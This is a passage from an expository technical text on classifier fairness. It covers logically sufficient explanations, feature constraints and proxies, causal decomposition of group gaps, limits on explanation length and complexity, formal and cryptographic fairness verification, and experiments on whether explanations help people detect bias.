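*Proof.* If the classifier is biased, it makes a biased decision about someone, and by Theorem 4 every sufficient reason for that decision contains a protected feature. Conversely, if some sufficient reason contains a protected feature, its unprotected part alone does not guarantee the decision, because the reason is minimal. Someone who matches that part therefore gets the opposite decision. Changing only that person's protected features to match the whole reason reverses the decision, so the classifier is biased.

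Lisa's decision is unbiased because one reason for it, good grades and an exam pass, guarantees admission for anyone. But the other reason includes her hometown, which proves that the classifier is biased. This second reason also helps identify someone harmed by the bias. Without the hometown, only good grades remain, and Nancy has those, but the school rejects her. It admits Heather, who differs from Nancy only in her hometown.

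Suppose the school tells Lisa, "We admitted you because you have good grades and passed the exam." This is a true and sufficient reason, but it doesn't show that the school favours men and people from rich hometowns.

Even Lisa's complete reason describes only one decision. Four yes-or-no features allow 16 possible applicants. The school's decision is biased for four of them, all of whom have good grades and failed the exam. Another four get unbiased decisions whose complete reasons include a protected feature, as Lisa's does. The complete reasons for the other eight contain no protected feature, so an auditor who saw only those would see no evidence of bias.

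To prove unawareness this way, an auditor needs only one sufficient reason per applicant, but must have one for every possible applicant. By Theorem 4, every true sufficient reason for a biased decision mentions a protected feature. The school can leave out Lisa's hometown in her explanation, but it has to mention Bob's sex or hometown in his.

Leaving out reasons can also make an unbiased decision look biased. Suppose a lender approves men who have savings and women who have a steady income. For a man with both, there are two sufficient reasons for approval. One is that he is male and has savings, and the other is that he has both savings and a steady income. The rule does not state the second reason explicitly, but that combination guarantees approval because the lender would also approve a woman with both. An explanation that gave only the first reason would wrongly suggest that his approval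 depended on his sex. Darwiche and Hirth note that an earlier algorithm could miss reasons of this kind. Finding all of them can take a lot of computation for large models.

### When features constrain one another

Theorems 4 and 5 assume that every combination of features is possible, but in practice some never occur. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) shows that ignoring this can change a verdict from fair to unfair or from unfair to fair.

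In one example, a free training course is open to people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave, and maternity leave is a protected feature. A decision that someone is eligible looks unfair because its only sufficient reason seems to be "not employed and not on maternity leave". But only employed people can be on maternity leave, so not being employed guarantees eligibility. The decision is fair because it has a sufficient reason that includes no protected feature.

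Cooper and Bousdira therefore change the definition of a sufficient reason in two ways. A reason only has to guarantee the decision for people who could exist. They also discard a reason if another one covers all the same people and more. They call the remaining reasons PI-explanations, after the logical term "prime implicant". A PI-explanation is fair if it contains no protected feature, and a decision is unfair if it has no fair PI-explanation.

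This can change what Lisa's reasons reveal. If everyone from a rich hometown passed the exam, "good grades and rich hometown" would cover only some of the people whom "good grades and passed the exam" covers. It would no longer count as one of her reasons, and the decision about Lisa would no longer reveal any bias. The school would still favour men, since it would admit a man with good grades who failed the exam but reject a woman with the same record.

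**Adoption.** In another example, an adoption agency considers three facts about a couple and a child: whether the first parent is the same race as the child, whether the second parent is, and whether the parents are the same race as each other. Only the last fact is protected, because using it could discriminate against mixed-race couples. Cooper and Bousdira assume that the agency may legitimately favour parents of the child's race. If any two of the facts are true, the third must be too, so only five combinations are possible.

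The table compares three rules. Rule A approves a couple if both parents match the child, or if neither does but they match each other. Rule B requires both parents to match the child, and Rule C requires at least one to match.

| Parent 1 matches child | Parent 2 matches child | Parents match each other | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Approve | Approve | Approve |
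| Yes | No | No | Reject | Reject | Approve |
| No | Yes | No | Reject | Reject | Approve |
| No | No | Yes | Approve | Reject | Reject |
| No | No | No | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Suppose the agency uses Rule A and approves a couple who both match the child. If the constraint is ignored, the only sufficient reason is that both parents are of the child's race, which seems fair. But the table shows that Rule A approves a couple exactly when the parents match each other. "The parents are of the same race" is therefore enough to guarantee approval, and it covers two kinds of family. The reason about the child covers only one of them, so it is discarded. The only remaining reason is the protected feature, so the decision is unfair. Rule A bans adoption by mixed-race couples, although its wording seems to be partly about the child.

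Sometimes the usual comparison between a man and a woman who are otherwise alike is impossible. Suppose the law allows only women to take three months of parental leave, and an employer gives bonuses only to men. A woman who has taken this leave gets no bonus. To show that the decision about her is biased, an auditor would need a man who has also taken the leave, but the law doesn't allow any man to take it.

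Her PI-explanation still reveals the problem. "Took three months of leave" guarantees that she gets no bonus, but so does "is a woman", which covers more people. The explanation therefore omits her leave and gives only her sex as the reason, so the decision is unfair.

### Three definitions of a fair classifier

Cooper and Bousdira give three definitions for a whole classifier:

- **Constrained unawareness:** two possible people who differ only in protected features always get the same decision.
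- **Existential fairness:** every decision has at least one fair PI-explanation.
- **Universal fairness:** every PI-explanation of every decision is fair.

Universal fairness implies existential fairness, which implies constrained unawareness. All three are equivalent when no constraint links protected features to unprotected ones.

Rule A fails all three. The last two families in the table differ only in whether the parents match each other, but under it the agency approves one and rejects the other. Rule B satisfies constrained unawareness and existential fairness but not universal fairness. It rejects every mixed-race couple, so "the parents are of different races" is a PI-explanation for each of those rejections. Rule C satisfies all three.

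A rule about working from home satisfies constrained unawareness but not existential fairness. A company lets employees work from home if they have recently taken parental leave, unless they work part-time and took leave both before and after the birth. The rule does not mention sex, but women who give birth have to take both kinds of leave. Men who work part-time cannot take both, so the exception applies only to women. When the company refuses a part-time woman who has taken leave, the only PI-explanation is that she is a woman and works part-time.

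Existential fairness has its own weakness when a proxy is perfect. Suppose a lender denies everyone in Group 2, and all of them live in one postcode area where nobody else lives. "Lives in that area" covers exactly the same people as "belongs to Group 2", so both remain as reasons. Every decision then has a fair PI-explanation, and the lender passes the existential fairness test.

Universal fairness would catch this lender, but it can be too strict. Cooper and Bousdira acknowledge that constraints can be so strong that only a classifier that gives everyone the same answer is universally fair. They suggest existential fairness as a general measure, but say the choice between the two depends on the application. In the adoption example, they think existential fairness may be insufficient, because Rule C shows that a universally fair rule is available.

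The verdict also depends on which features are protected. If sex is protected, it seems natural to protect maternity leave too. But protecting every feature logically linked to maternity leave would include employment, which in the example is not limited to one sex. Cooper and Bousdira suggest using a causal diagram to extend protection only to features that the original protected features influence. They leave experts in each field to decide whether any of those influences are acceptable.

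### Whether logical completeness reaches proxies

Most proxies are less certain indicators of group membership than these constraints. If a classifier approves anyone who owns a home, the complete reason for every approval is "owns a home". The classifier is therefore unbiased by Darwiche and Hirth's definition, even in a town where it approves 60% of Group 1 and 30% of Group 2.

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems*, try to extend the theory to proxies by adding background knowledge, meaning constraints that all real people satisfy. They call one feature a proxy for another if, in some context, its value reveals the other's value and the context alone does not. In the German credit data they use, for example, no single woman applied for a car loan, so being single reveals that a car loan applicant is a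 man.

Sonna and Grastien apply this to Yahya, a male applicant whom a small neural network rated as a good credit risk. The explanation contains his age, savings, loan duration, loan purpose (a car) and marital status (single). It does not include sex, but given the background knowledge, it can apply only to men. Sonna and Grastien count this as proxy discrimination. By their definition, a decision is biased if every explanation for it either contains the protected feature or covers only real people who have the same value of that feature.

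They also prove that whenever such a proxy exists, two models can make the same decision about every real person even though only one is biased by Darwiche and Hirth's definition. One model ignores sex. The other is identical except that it reverses the decision for one imaginary applicant, a single woman who wants a car loan. Her file matches a real man's in everything except sex, so switching the sex in his file changes the second model's decision. An auditor who tests impossible files can therefore find bias that affects no real applicant.

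Finding a proxy does not show whether the model treated Yahya fairly, so Sonna and Grastien also ask whether women with the same aptitude for a loan get the same decision. They match Yahya's explanation with one for women who have the same values for age, savings and loan duration but are not single. The model rates these women as good risks too, so Sonna and Grastien conclude that it treated Yahya fairly. In matching the two explanations, they assume that a single man who wants a car and a woman who is not single are equally suitable for a loan, which would have to be justified with evidence from outside the model.

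The method detects only proxies that reveal group membership with certainty. Home ownership does not count as a proxy in the example above, because both groups include homeowners. The finding about Yahya is also fragile, since one car loan application from a single woman would refute the constraint it relies on. Cooper and Bousdira describe logical constraints as a special case of statistical correlation and leave the general case to future work. A logically complete explanation can therefore show every way a decision depends on home ownership without showing that home ownership is related to race.

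### How the features arose

Explaining why fewer members of Group 2 own homes requires evidence about the world as well as the classifier. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, show how to divide a gap between groups into three parts:

- **Direct:** the decision-maker uses group membership itself.
- **Indirect:** group membership affects another feature, which affects the decision.
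- **Spurious:** some background factor is related to both group membership and the decision, but group membership does not cause it.

Suppose a lender approves 65% of Group 1 and 45% of Group 2. The relevant background factor is whether people were born in the north, where more people own homes.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the north | 60 | 40 |
| Born in the north, and own a home | 48 | 24 |
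| Born in the south | 40 | 60 |
| Born in the south, and own a home | 12 | 6 |
| Approval rate for homeowners | 85% | 80% |
| Approval rate for everyone else | 35% | 30% |
| All approved | 65 | 45 |

To divide the gap of 20 points, start with Group 1 and replace its characteristics with those of Group 2 one at a time:

1. Change only the birthplaces. With 40 people from the north and 60 from the south, 32 + 18 = 50 would own homes instead of 60. The lender would approve 0.85 × 50 + 0.35 × 50 = 60 people. The spurious part of the gap is 5 points.
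2. Also change the rates of home ownership within each region. Now 24 + 6 = 30 people own homes, and the lender approves 0.85 × 30 + 0.35 × 70 = 50. The indirect part is 10 points.
3. Also apply the lender's lower approval rates for Group 2. It approves 0.80 × 30 + 0.30 × 70 = 45. The direct part is 5 points.

In symbols, let z be the background factor and w the feature that group membership affects. Write r(a, w, z) for the approval rate of people in group a with those values. The three parts of Group 2's rate minus Group 1's are:

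spurious = Σ r(1, w, z) × P(w | 1, z) × [P(z | 2) − P(z | 1)]

indirect = Σ r(1, w, z) × [P(w | 2, z) − P(w | 1, z)] × P(z | 2)

direct = Σ [r(2, w, z) − r(1, w, z)] × P(w | 2, z) × P(z | 2)

Each sum covers every combination of w and z. The intermediate terms cancel, so the parts always add up to the whole gap. Zhang and Bareinboim call this result the causal explanation formula. It does not require linear relationships between features.

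The formula has a second version, which starts from the other group and can divide the gap differently. Suppose the lender treated homeowners in both groups the same but approved 35% of other applicants in Group 1 and 25% in Group 2. The total gap would be 22 points. The version above uses the share of Group 2 who do not own a home, which is 70%, so the direct part is 7 points. The second version uses the share in Group 1, which is 40%, so the direct part is 4 points. Both calculations are correct, and an auditor who reports one should state which.

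A gap of zero can hide large effects that cancel out. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the gap was less than 1 percentage point because direct and indirect effects of about 80 points each offset one another. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) gives a small example in which women face a direct disadvantage of one-sixth and a spurious advantage of the same size. In *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), Plečko and Bareinboim prove that training a model to satisfy demographic parity is almost never enough to remove the separate effects.

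### Which causes are acceptable

Dividing a gap into direct, indirect and spurious effects does not by itself determine how much of it is unfair. Plečko and Bareinboim discuss admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where the data showed a 14% difference in favour of men. Using an applicant's sex would be unacceptable, but men and women may also have tended to apply to different departments, and using the choice of department might be acceptable. Plečko and Bareinboim connect direct effects to disparate treatment, and indirect and spurious effects to disparate impact, which a business need can justify.

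Zhang and Bareinboim describe an imaginary company that hires only well-educated people, in a society where education makes people less religious. In their simulation, the company hires non-believers and rejects believers, but religion has no direct or indirect effect on hiring, and the whole gap is spurious. Logically complete explanations would mention only education. The causal analysis also shows that education produced the religious gap, but a court would still have to decide whether the job requires that education.

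*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) describes how users can make this kind of choice when a language model generates fictional applicant profiles. A user can remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keep the effects that pass through education. A user who permits a feature should also permit every feature that influences it and is affected by sex. Otherwise, determining the size of the permitted effect from the data may require stronger assumptions. In lending, if group membership affects income and income affects home ownership, an analyst who permits the use of home ownership might also have to permit the use of income.

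### Assumptions behind the decomposition

The calculation depends on a causal diagram. The diagram in the lending example treats birthplace as a background factor that group membership does not cause. Another analyst might argue that past discrimination determined where Group 2 families could live, so group membership partly determines birthplace. The same data would then give a spurious part of zero and an indirect part of 15 points. Plečko and Bareinboim stress that statistics alone cannot distinguish such mechanisms, even with unlimited data.

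The formulas also assume that no unrecorded factor confounds the relationships. If family wealth affected both home ownership and the lender's decision but was missing from the data, the estimate of the indirect part could be wrong. And the data must include comparable people from both groups. In the parental-leave example, no man can take three months of leave, so the records cannot show how the employer would treat a man who did.

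Querying the classifier directly avoids some of these problems for the direct effect, but separating indirect from spurious effects still depends on the diagram. All these effects are also averages, so effects on different people can cancel out, and *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that observed data alone cannot reveal the effect on an individual.

When the data do not determine an effect, researchers may still be able to calculate a range for it. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) use an algorithm to find causal diagrams that fit the data, discard those that conflict with expert knowledge, and estimate a range across the rest. They applied the method to COMPAS and found that the higher scores of African-American defendants reflected a spurious effect, and that being older directly lowered the score. This is consistent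 with Rudin's suggestion that COMPAS relies on age and other factors correlated with race. These findings do not show that the scores are fair, since people can still disagree about whether a risk score should use those factors.

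## Why full explanations are costly, and how fairness is proved without them

A functionally complete explanation would show whether a model satisfies fairness through unawareness. But for most large models it would be too long to read, and checking even a short model can take too much computation. An auditor who wants to prove one fairness property does not need one that is complete.

### Limits on length

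Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a given function. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses it to prove that an explanation much simpler than the model must disagree with the model somewhere. If f is the model, g the explanation and K the Kolmogorov complexity, then for some constant c:

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x

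The theorem follows almost immediately from the definition. If g agreed with f on every input, the program for g would also compute f. But that program is shorter than the shortest program that computes f, which is a contradiction. The theorem is a precise version of Rudin's point that a separate explanation of a truly opaque model must be wrong about some inputs.

One wrong answer in a billion would satisfy the theorem, and the theorem does not identify which inputs are affected. It also compares the explanation with the shortest program equivalent to the model, not with the model as the developer stores it. That program can be short even when the model looks opaque, as with Darwiche and Hirth's admissions classifier. No general method can determine whether a model has a short equivalent, because no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every function.

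Rao also estimates how long an approximate explanation might have to be. Suppose a score depends on d features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and two files' scores never differ by more than the distance between the files. One way to explain the score is to divide each feature's range into m equal parts and list the score at the centre of every cell. The error is then at most √d/(2m). To keep the error within 0.1, two features need 8 parts each, or 64 cells, while ten features need 16 parts each, or about 1.1 trillion. These figures are upper limits, because a score with a simple formula needs no such table.

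Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's accuracy to the trade-off. They study systems whose outputs can be partly random, such as language models. Their inequality uses these quantities:

- Q(y | x) is the probability that the system gives output y for input x.
- |e| is the length, in characters, of a completely faithful explanation of how the system responds to x.
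- b is the largest number of bits needed to encode a character.
- C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x.
- c is a constant that does not depend on the system, x or y.

The inequality is:

−log Q(y | x) + b|e| + 2 log(b|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

The first term is the system's prediction loss when y is the correct output. So the loss plus the length of the explanation, with a small correction, cannot be much less than the complexity of the task. The same holds for averages over many inputs and their correct outputs.

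The proof uses a faithful explanation as part of a program that outputs y. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate Q, then use a standard coding method to identify y with about −log Q(y | x) extra bits. The logarithmic correction accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

For example, suppose the correct answer to a question takes 10,000 bits to describe, even to someone who has the question, and the system's loss is 2,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, a faithful explanation of how the system responds to that one question needs about 7,974 bits, or 1,140 characters at 7 bits each.

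The theorem has a strong requirement that a fixed program be able to calculate the probability of every output from the explanation, to any precision. Suzuki and Wang do not define interpretability, but assume that a very long explanation cannot be interpretable. They also cannot calculate the complexity of real tasks, so it remains a hypothesis that tasks such as writing text are complex enough for the limit to matter.

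The inequality sets almost no limit for a lender's classifier. A program needs only a few bits to print "approve" or "deny", so C(y | x) is never larger than a small constant. The limit matters for long outputs, such as an essay or the decisions on a million loan files treated as a single output.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. Neither result rules out a short proof that a model has one particular property.

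### How hard it is to show that a feature never matters

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) examines how the time needed to answer questions about a model grows with the model's size. The table gives some of the results it reports for models with yes-or-no features, including several from earlier work.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
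| Would switching this feature change this person's decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Can k or fewer of this person's features guarantee the decision? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this feature irrelevant to every possible decision? | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

"Polynomial" means that running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which is usually manageable. For a coNP-complete question, one counterexample proves that the answer is no. But unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can quickly confirm a yes in every case. For NP-complete questions this is reversed, so a yes has a short proof. Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions are probably harder than both. For a neural network, finding the shortest sufficient reason for one person's decision is therefore probably harder than proving that sex affects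 nobody's decision.

An auditor can test several protected features one at a time if every combination of features is possible and the test covers every possible applicant. Testing them one at a time does not work for a single decision, as Bob's case in the admissions example shows. A test of all applicants would also include Heather, whose decision reverses if only her hometown changes.

**Decision trees.** The method of Bassan and colleagues looks for pairs of leaves, one approving and one denying, that the same applicant could reach by changing only the protected feature. Suppose a tree first splits applicants by sex, then checks whether women have a stable income and whether men have savings, and approves anyone who passes. A woman with a stable income and no savings reaches an approving leaf, and a man with the same finances reaches a denying one, so sex affects the decision. If the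 tree checked for a stable income in both men and women, no such pair would exist, and sex would never affect a decision even though the tree splits on it first. A tree with 256 leaves has at most 16,384 pairs to check.

A linear model adds up points and compares the total with a threshold. Bassan and colleagues prove that it is hard to determine whether group membership can ever change such a model's decision. They do this by relating the question to the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total. Suppose four unprotected features are worth 4, 7, 9 and 15 points, membership of Group 1 is worth half a point, and the lender approves anyone with more than 17.25 points. Group membership could matter only to someone with exactly 17 points from the other features, and no combination gives 17, so the half point never changes a decision. If the threshold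 were 16.25, group membership would decide the outcome for anyone with only the 7-point and 9-point features.

With four features, anyone can check all 16 combinations, but 50 features have about 10^15. The problem is hard only when the weights have many digits. If a scorecard has 20 features, each worth a whole number of points between −10 and 10, the total must be one of 401 whole numbers. Software can find which totals are achievable by adding one feature at a time, in about 8,000 steps.

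**Neural networks.** A linear model is a neural network without hidden layers, so the question is at least as hard for neural networks in general. Bassan and colleagues show that adding hidden layers does not move the question into a harder complexity class. These results describe the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to check.

**Compiled circuits.** Software can convert ("compile") some classifiers into an equivalent decision diagram, as with the admissions classifier. If the questions on every path through the diagram cover features in the same order, and each feature at most once, software can check one person's decision in time at most proportional to the diagram's size. It follows the person's own answers for unprotected features and both possible answers for protected ones, visiting each question at most once. For Bob, some of these paths lead to admission and one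 leads to rejection, so the decision depends on protected features.

Checking the whole classifier is just as fast. Software first merges identical parts of the diagram and removes any test whose outcomes both lead to the same place. The reduced diagram tests a feature exactly when that feature affects some decision, so an auditor only has to search it for protected features. Compilation is the difficult step, and it can produce an enormous diagram. A fast way to compile every linear model would also solve the coNP-complete problem above quickly.

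When features constrain one another, a fairness test can use constrained unawareness, which compares only people who could exist. Cooper and Bousdira prove that this is also coNP-complete to test. If the classifier and the constraints can be written as logical formulas, one call to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, can settle it. Their two definitions based on explanations, universal and existential fairness, may be much harder to test. Universal fairness is in the class Π₃ᵖ and existential fairness is in Π₄ᵖ, where the number counts alternating layers of "for every" and "there exists". These are upper limits, and the exact difficulty is unknown. When no constraint links protected features to unprotected ones, one SAT call is enough for all three definitions.

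Some explanations are easier to compute if they only have to hold on average. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) look for a set of features such that two people who match on them usually get the same decision. On a fixed dataset, software can find in polynomial time a set from which no feature can be removed, even for a neural network. The corresponding problem for one person's decision is NP-hard. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) find nearly the best set of a given size with black-box access, without relying on a fixed dataset.

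Neither kind of explanation proves unawareness. If people with the same income and debts get the same decision 98% of the time, the decisions in the remaining 2% of cases could still depend on race. Koriche and Bounia also assume that features are statistically independent, so no feature in their setting can be a proxy for another.

### Proving one property

A fairness certificate needs to be complete only about the property it claims. Suppose a neural network has an input for sex, but every connection from that input has a weight of zero. Whatever the rest of the network does, its output depends only on the other features, so for some function g:

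f(x, a) = g(x) = f(x, a′)

An auditor can prove that a neural network satisfies fairness through unawareness by checking that every weight connecting the protected attribute to the first layer is zero. If the first layer has 1,000 neurons, the auditor has to check 1,000 weights, however many parameters the later layers have. The auditor learns almost nothing about how the network decides.

This is consistent with the result that the question is coNP-complete, because the hard cases are models that receive the protected feature and whose decisions may or may not depend on it. A developer can avoid these cases by leaving the feature out. As with a readable rule, the auditor still has to check where the other inputs come from.

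The proof does not cover proxies. Cooper and Bousdira give an extreme example with three yes-or-no features, in which the protected feature is "yes" when exactly one of the other two is "yes", and "no" otherwise. A network could receive only the two unprotected features and approve people who have exactly one of them. It would satisfy unawareness, yet approve everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

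This classifier fails existential fairness, because the only PI-explanation for each decision is the protected feature. But existential fairness is a different property and needs its own proof, as do demographic parity and equalised odds.

### How verifiers prove unawareness

When a network does use a protected feature as an input, a program called a verifier can try to prove that it never changes a decision. Researchers in this field often call this property individual fairness. Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, express it as a search for a counterexample. They describe two copies of the network to a constraint solver, and ask for two files with these features:

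- All unprotected features are the same.
- The protected feature is different.
- One copy approves and the other denies.

Any such pair the solver finds is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the network satisfies unawareness for the whole range of inputs. If it runs out of time, the result is unknown.

The search is slow because each neuron calculates a weighted sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative, so the solver may have to consider two cases per neuron. With 100 neurons, that makes up to 2^100 cases, or about 10^30. Biswas and Rajan therefore split the range of inputs into smaller parts and look for neurons that always output zero within a part. Suppose a neuron calculates 2x − 3y − 1, where x and y lie between 0 and 1. The sum can be anything from −4 to 1, but in the part where x is at most 0.4, it is at most −0.2, so the verifier can delete the neuron there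 without changing any output.

They can also delete neurons that seem to be almost always inactive. This can change the network's decisions, so the proof then applies to the smaller network, which the developer would have to deploy instead of the original.

Biswas and Rajan tested 25 networks from four sources. A standard solver ran for days without answering the question, whereas their method answered most queries within an hour. An auditor can also broaden the question, for example by allowing the two people's ages to differ by up to five years, or narrow it, for example to people in sales who work more than 50 hours a week.

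*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) replaces the exact search with calculated limits on the network's output. Suppose that in one part of the input range, the limits are 0.1 and 1.8 for women and 0.3 and 2.1 for men, and the network approves anyone above zero. It must approve everyone in that part, so sex makes no difference there. If the lower limit for women were −0.2, the result would be undecided, because the calculated limits can be wider than the true range. The verifier would split that part and check each piece.

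Their example is a small hiring network with three inputs: an interview score from 1 to 5, sex, and experience from 0 to 5 years. There are 30 possible pairs of a man and a woman who are otherwise identical. The verifier cannot decide the whole range at once, so it proceeds as follows:

1. It separates scores of 4 and 5 from the rest and proves that sex never matters there. This covers 12 pairs, or 40%.
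2. It separates scores of 3 and proves the same. This covers another 6 pairs, or 20%.
3. Scores of 1 and 2 remain undecided, and this part contains a counterexample. With a score of 1 and three years of experience, the network accepts the woman and rejects the man.

The network does not satisfy unawareness, but at least 60% of the possible pairs get equal treatment. That percentage is of possible files, not real applicants. If 70% of real applicants scored 1 or 2, the proof would cover only 30% of applicants.

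Kim and colleagues tested networks trained on four standard datasets about bank marketing, credit, income and reoffending. Their verifier often finished in seconds. Fairify often reached the 30-minute time limit with little or none of the input range certified, and it certified only networks with at most 100 neurons. These results look worse than those Biswas and Rajan reported for Fairify, perhaps partly because a single counterexample can answer one of Biswas and Rajan's queries without certifying any of the input range.

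*NNV3* (2026) describes a newer verifier that checks one file at a time. On US census income data, it proved for 87% to 89% of files that changing only the sensitive attribute would not alter the decision, taking 0.72 to 0.78 seconds per file. For an attribute with two recorded values, an auditor could get an exact answer more easily by running the model once with each value. The verifier is more useful when other features can also vary within a range, because no finite number of queries covers a continuous range. The share of files it could certify fell as that range grew. Certifying every file in a dataset would still leave other possible files unchecked.

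Other researchers build fairness into training. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts with networks that Fairify has proved fair for the entire input space and trains them with a method that aims to keep them fair.

### Forests, group measures and errors in the verifier

Verifying a random forest is much harder than verifying a single tree. A forest of 100 trees with eight leaves each has 8^100 combinations of leaves, or about 2 × 10^90, although many of them are impossible. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (Ranzato, Urban and Zanella, 2021) verifies forests by calculating with whole sets of inputs at once. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) notes that exact verification is NP-complete and offers a method that can stop at any time and still give upper and lower limits. For example, it might show that the most a score can move when a protected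 feature changes is between 0.03 and 0.11, which would certify a tolerance of 0.15 but not one of 0.05.

A single counterexample does not show how serious a model's unfairness is. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) criticises verifiers that return either a proof or a counterexample, because developers cannot tell from these which violations matter most. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) records each violating pair and the path it takes through every tree to measure how widespread the violations are.

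Verifiers can also prove demographic parity if they have a population model. FairSquare, an early tool, splits the input space into boxes and adds up their probabilities. Suppose that after some splitting, the boxes that are certainly approved contain 40% of Group 1 and 35% of Group 2, and undecided boxes contain another 10% of each group. The approval rate must then be between 40% and 50% in Group 1 and between 35% and 45% in Group 2, so the gap could be anywhere from −5 to 15 points. Further splitting might narrow the rates to 44–45% and 41–42%. The gap would then be between 2 and 4 points, which is small enough to prove parity within a tolerance of 5 points. Unlike a sampling audit, this calculation has no sampling error, but the result is only as accurate as the population model.

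According to *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), a verifier's failure to find a counterexample proves that a network is fair only if the verifier represents the network exactly and explores every case. The verifier can also contain mistakes. If it split interview scores from 1 to 5 into 1–2 and 4–5, it would never check a score of 3. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) addresses this risk for one verifier by proving that a formal model of its splitting procedure is correct. The paper then tests the actual Python program against that model, because the proof does not guarantee that the program matches it.

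### Cryptographic proofs

Verifiers need white-box access, which companies may refuse, and a company could replace its model after passing. Cryptography can help with both problems. The company first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an outsider check that a statement about the committed parameters is true without learning anything else about them. For example, a lender could prove that every weight from the input for sex is zero without revealing the other weights.

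The lender can link this certificate to actual decisions by giving each applicant a second proof that the committed model produced the decision from the applicant's file. If the lender switched to another model, it could not produce valid proofs for decisions on which the two models differ. This prevents the manipulation that Verma and colleagues identified, where a company keeps its answers on the audited files but changes them for everyone else.

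Two systems from 2024 apply these ideas to different claims. FairProof proves fairness guarantees for a neural network's individual decisions. OATH proves that a model satisfies a group fairness measure and links the proof to the answers clients receive.

Proving every calculation that a large network makes on a dataset is slow. *FairZK* (2025) avoids this by calculating limits on unfairness from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs. One quantity it uses is the spectral norm of a layer's weights, the largest factor by which those weights can stretch the difference between two inputs. As a simplified example, suppose the factors for three layers are 2, 1.5 and 0.5, and the steps between them do not magnify differences. The factors multiply to 1.5, so if two inputs differ by 0.1, their scores can differ by at most 0.15. *FairZK* produced a proof for a model with 47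 million parameters in 343 seconds.

That model is far larger than the networks of about 100 neurons that early verifiers could handle, but the two kinds of proof are not directly comparable. *FairZK* proves an upper limit on the gap, calculated from the model's parameters. This limit may be much larger than the true gap, so a fair model could fail to qualify. Fairify searches for an exact answer about every possible file.

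A zero-knowledge proof can also be valid and still support a wrong conclusion if the lender supplies false summary statistics about its applicants, so someone independent has to check those statistics. Because the model stays secret, outsiders cannot read it to look for proxies or find out which features cause a gap.

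## Whether explanations help people and courts detect unfairness

Audits, verifiers and cryptographic proofs are tools for specialists. Loan applicants, loan officers and judges are more likely to see an explanation of a single decision. Researchers have tested in experiments whether people who see such explanations notice unfair models and make fairer decisions themselves.

### Rating a model's fairness

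Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, ran an early experiment with 160 US workers from an online marketplace for small tasks. They trained two logistic regressions on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending. One used the original data. For the other, they altered the data to reduce racial bias, which moved the model's weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036. Each participant judged six predictions by one of these models, with one of four kinds of explanation:

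- **Influence:** plus and minus signs for the weight the model gives each feature.
- **Demographic:** for each feature, the share of matching people in the training data who had the predicted outcome.
- **Sensitivity:** the changes to the defendant's features that would reverse the prediction.
- **Case-based:** the share of identical past cases that had the predicted outcome.

In two of the six cases, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction of the model trained on the original data. Participants used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how fairly the software made each prediction.

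Participants rated those two cases as less fair than the other four (F(1, 144) = 28.86, p < 0.001), and the model trained on the original data as less fair than the other model (F(1, 137) = 4.68, p = 0.03). These results convert to a partial eta squared (a measure of effect size from 0 to 1) of about 0.17, which is large by the usual rule of thumb, and 0.03, which is small. They therefore reacted much more to individual unfair predictions than to a model that was unfair overall.

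Sensitivity explanations exposed the unfair cases most clearly, for example by showing that the model would have rated a defendant as low-risk if he had been white. But they lowered ratings of the biased model's fairness only among participants who already thought it unfair to use race, not among the 33% who were neutral or thought it fair.

Dodge and colleagues deliberately chose many revealing cases. Race could reverse the prediction for only 23 of the roughly 1,000 people in their test data, so someone who read six randomly chosen explanations would have about a 1 in 8 chance of seeing at least one such case.

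### Making fairer decisions

People who notice that a model is biased may still follow its advice. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 US participants to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model that favoured men. Among the applicants each participant saw, the model predicted that 3 of every 5 men and 2 of every 5 women would repay.

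For 119 participants, the model used the applicant's sex. For the other 231, it used the applicant's university, a proxy for sex because some of the universities were women's colleges. The researchers added invented entries for sex and university to real loan records to control how closely the two were linked.

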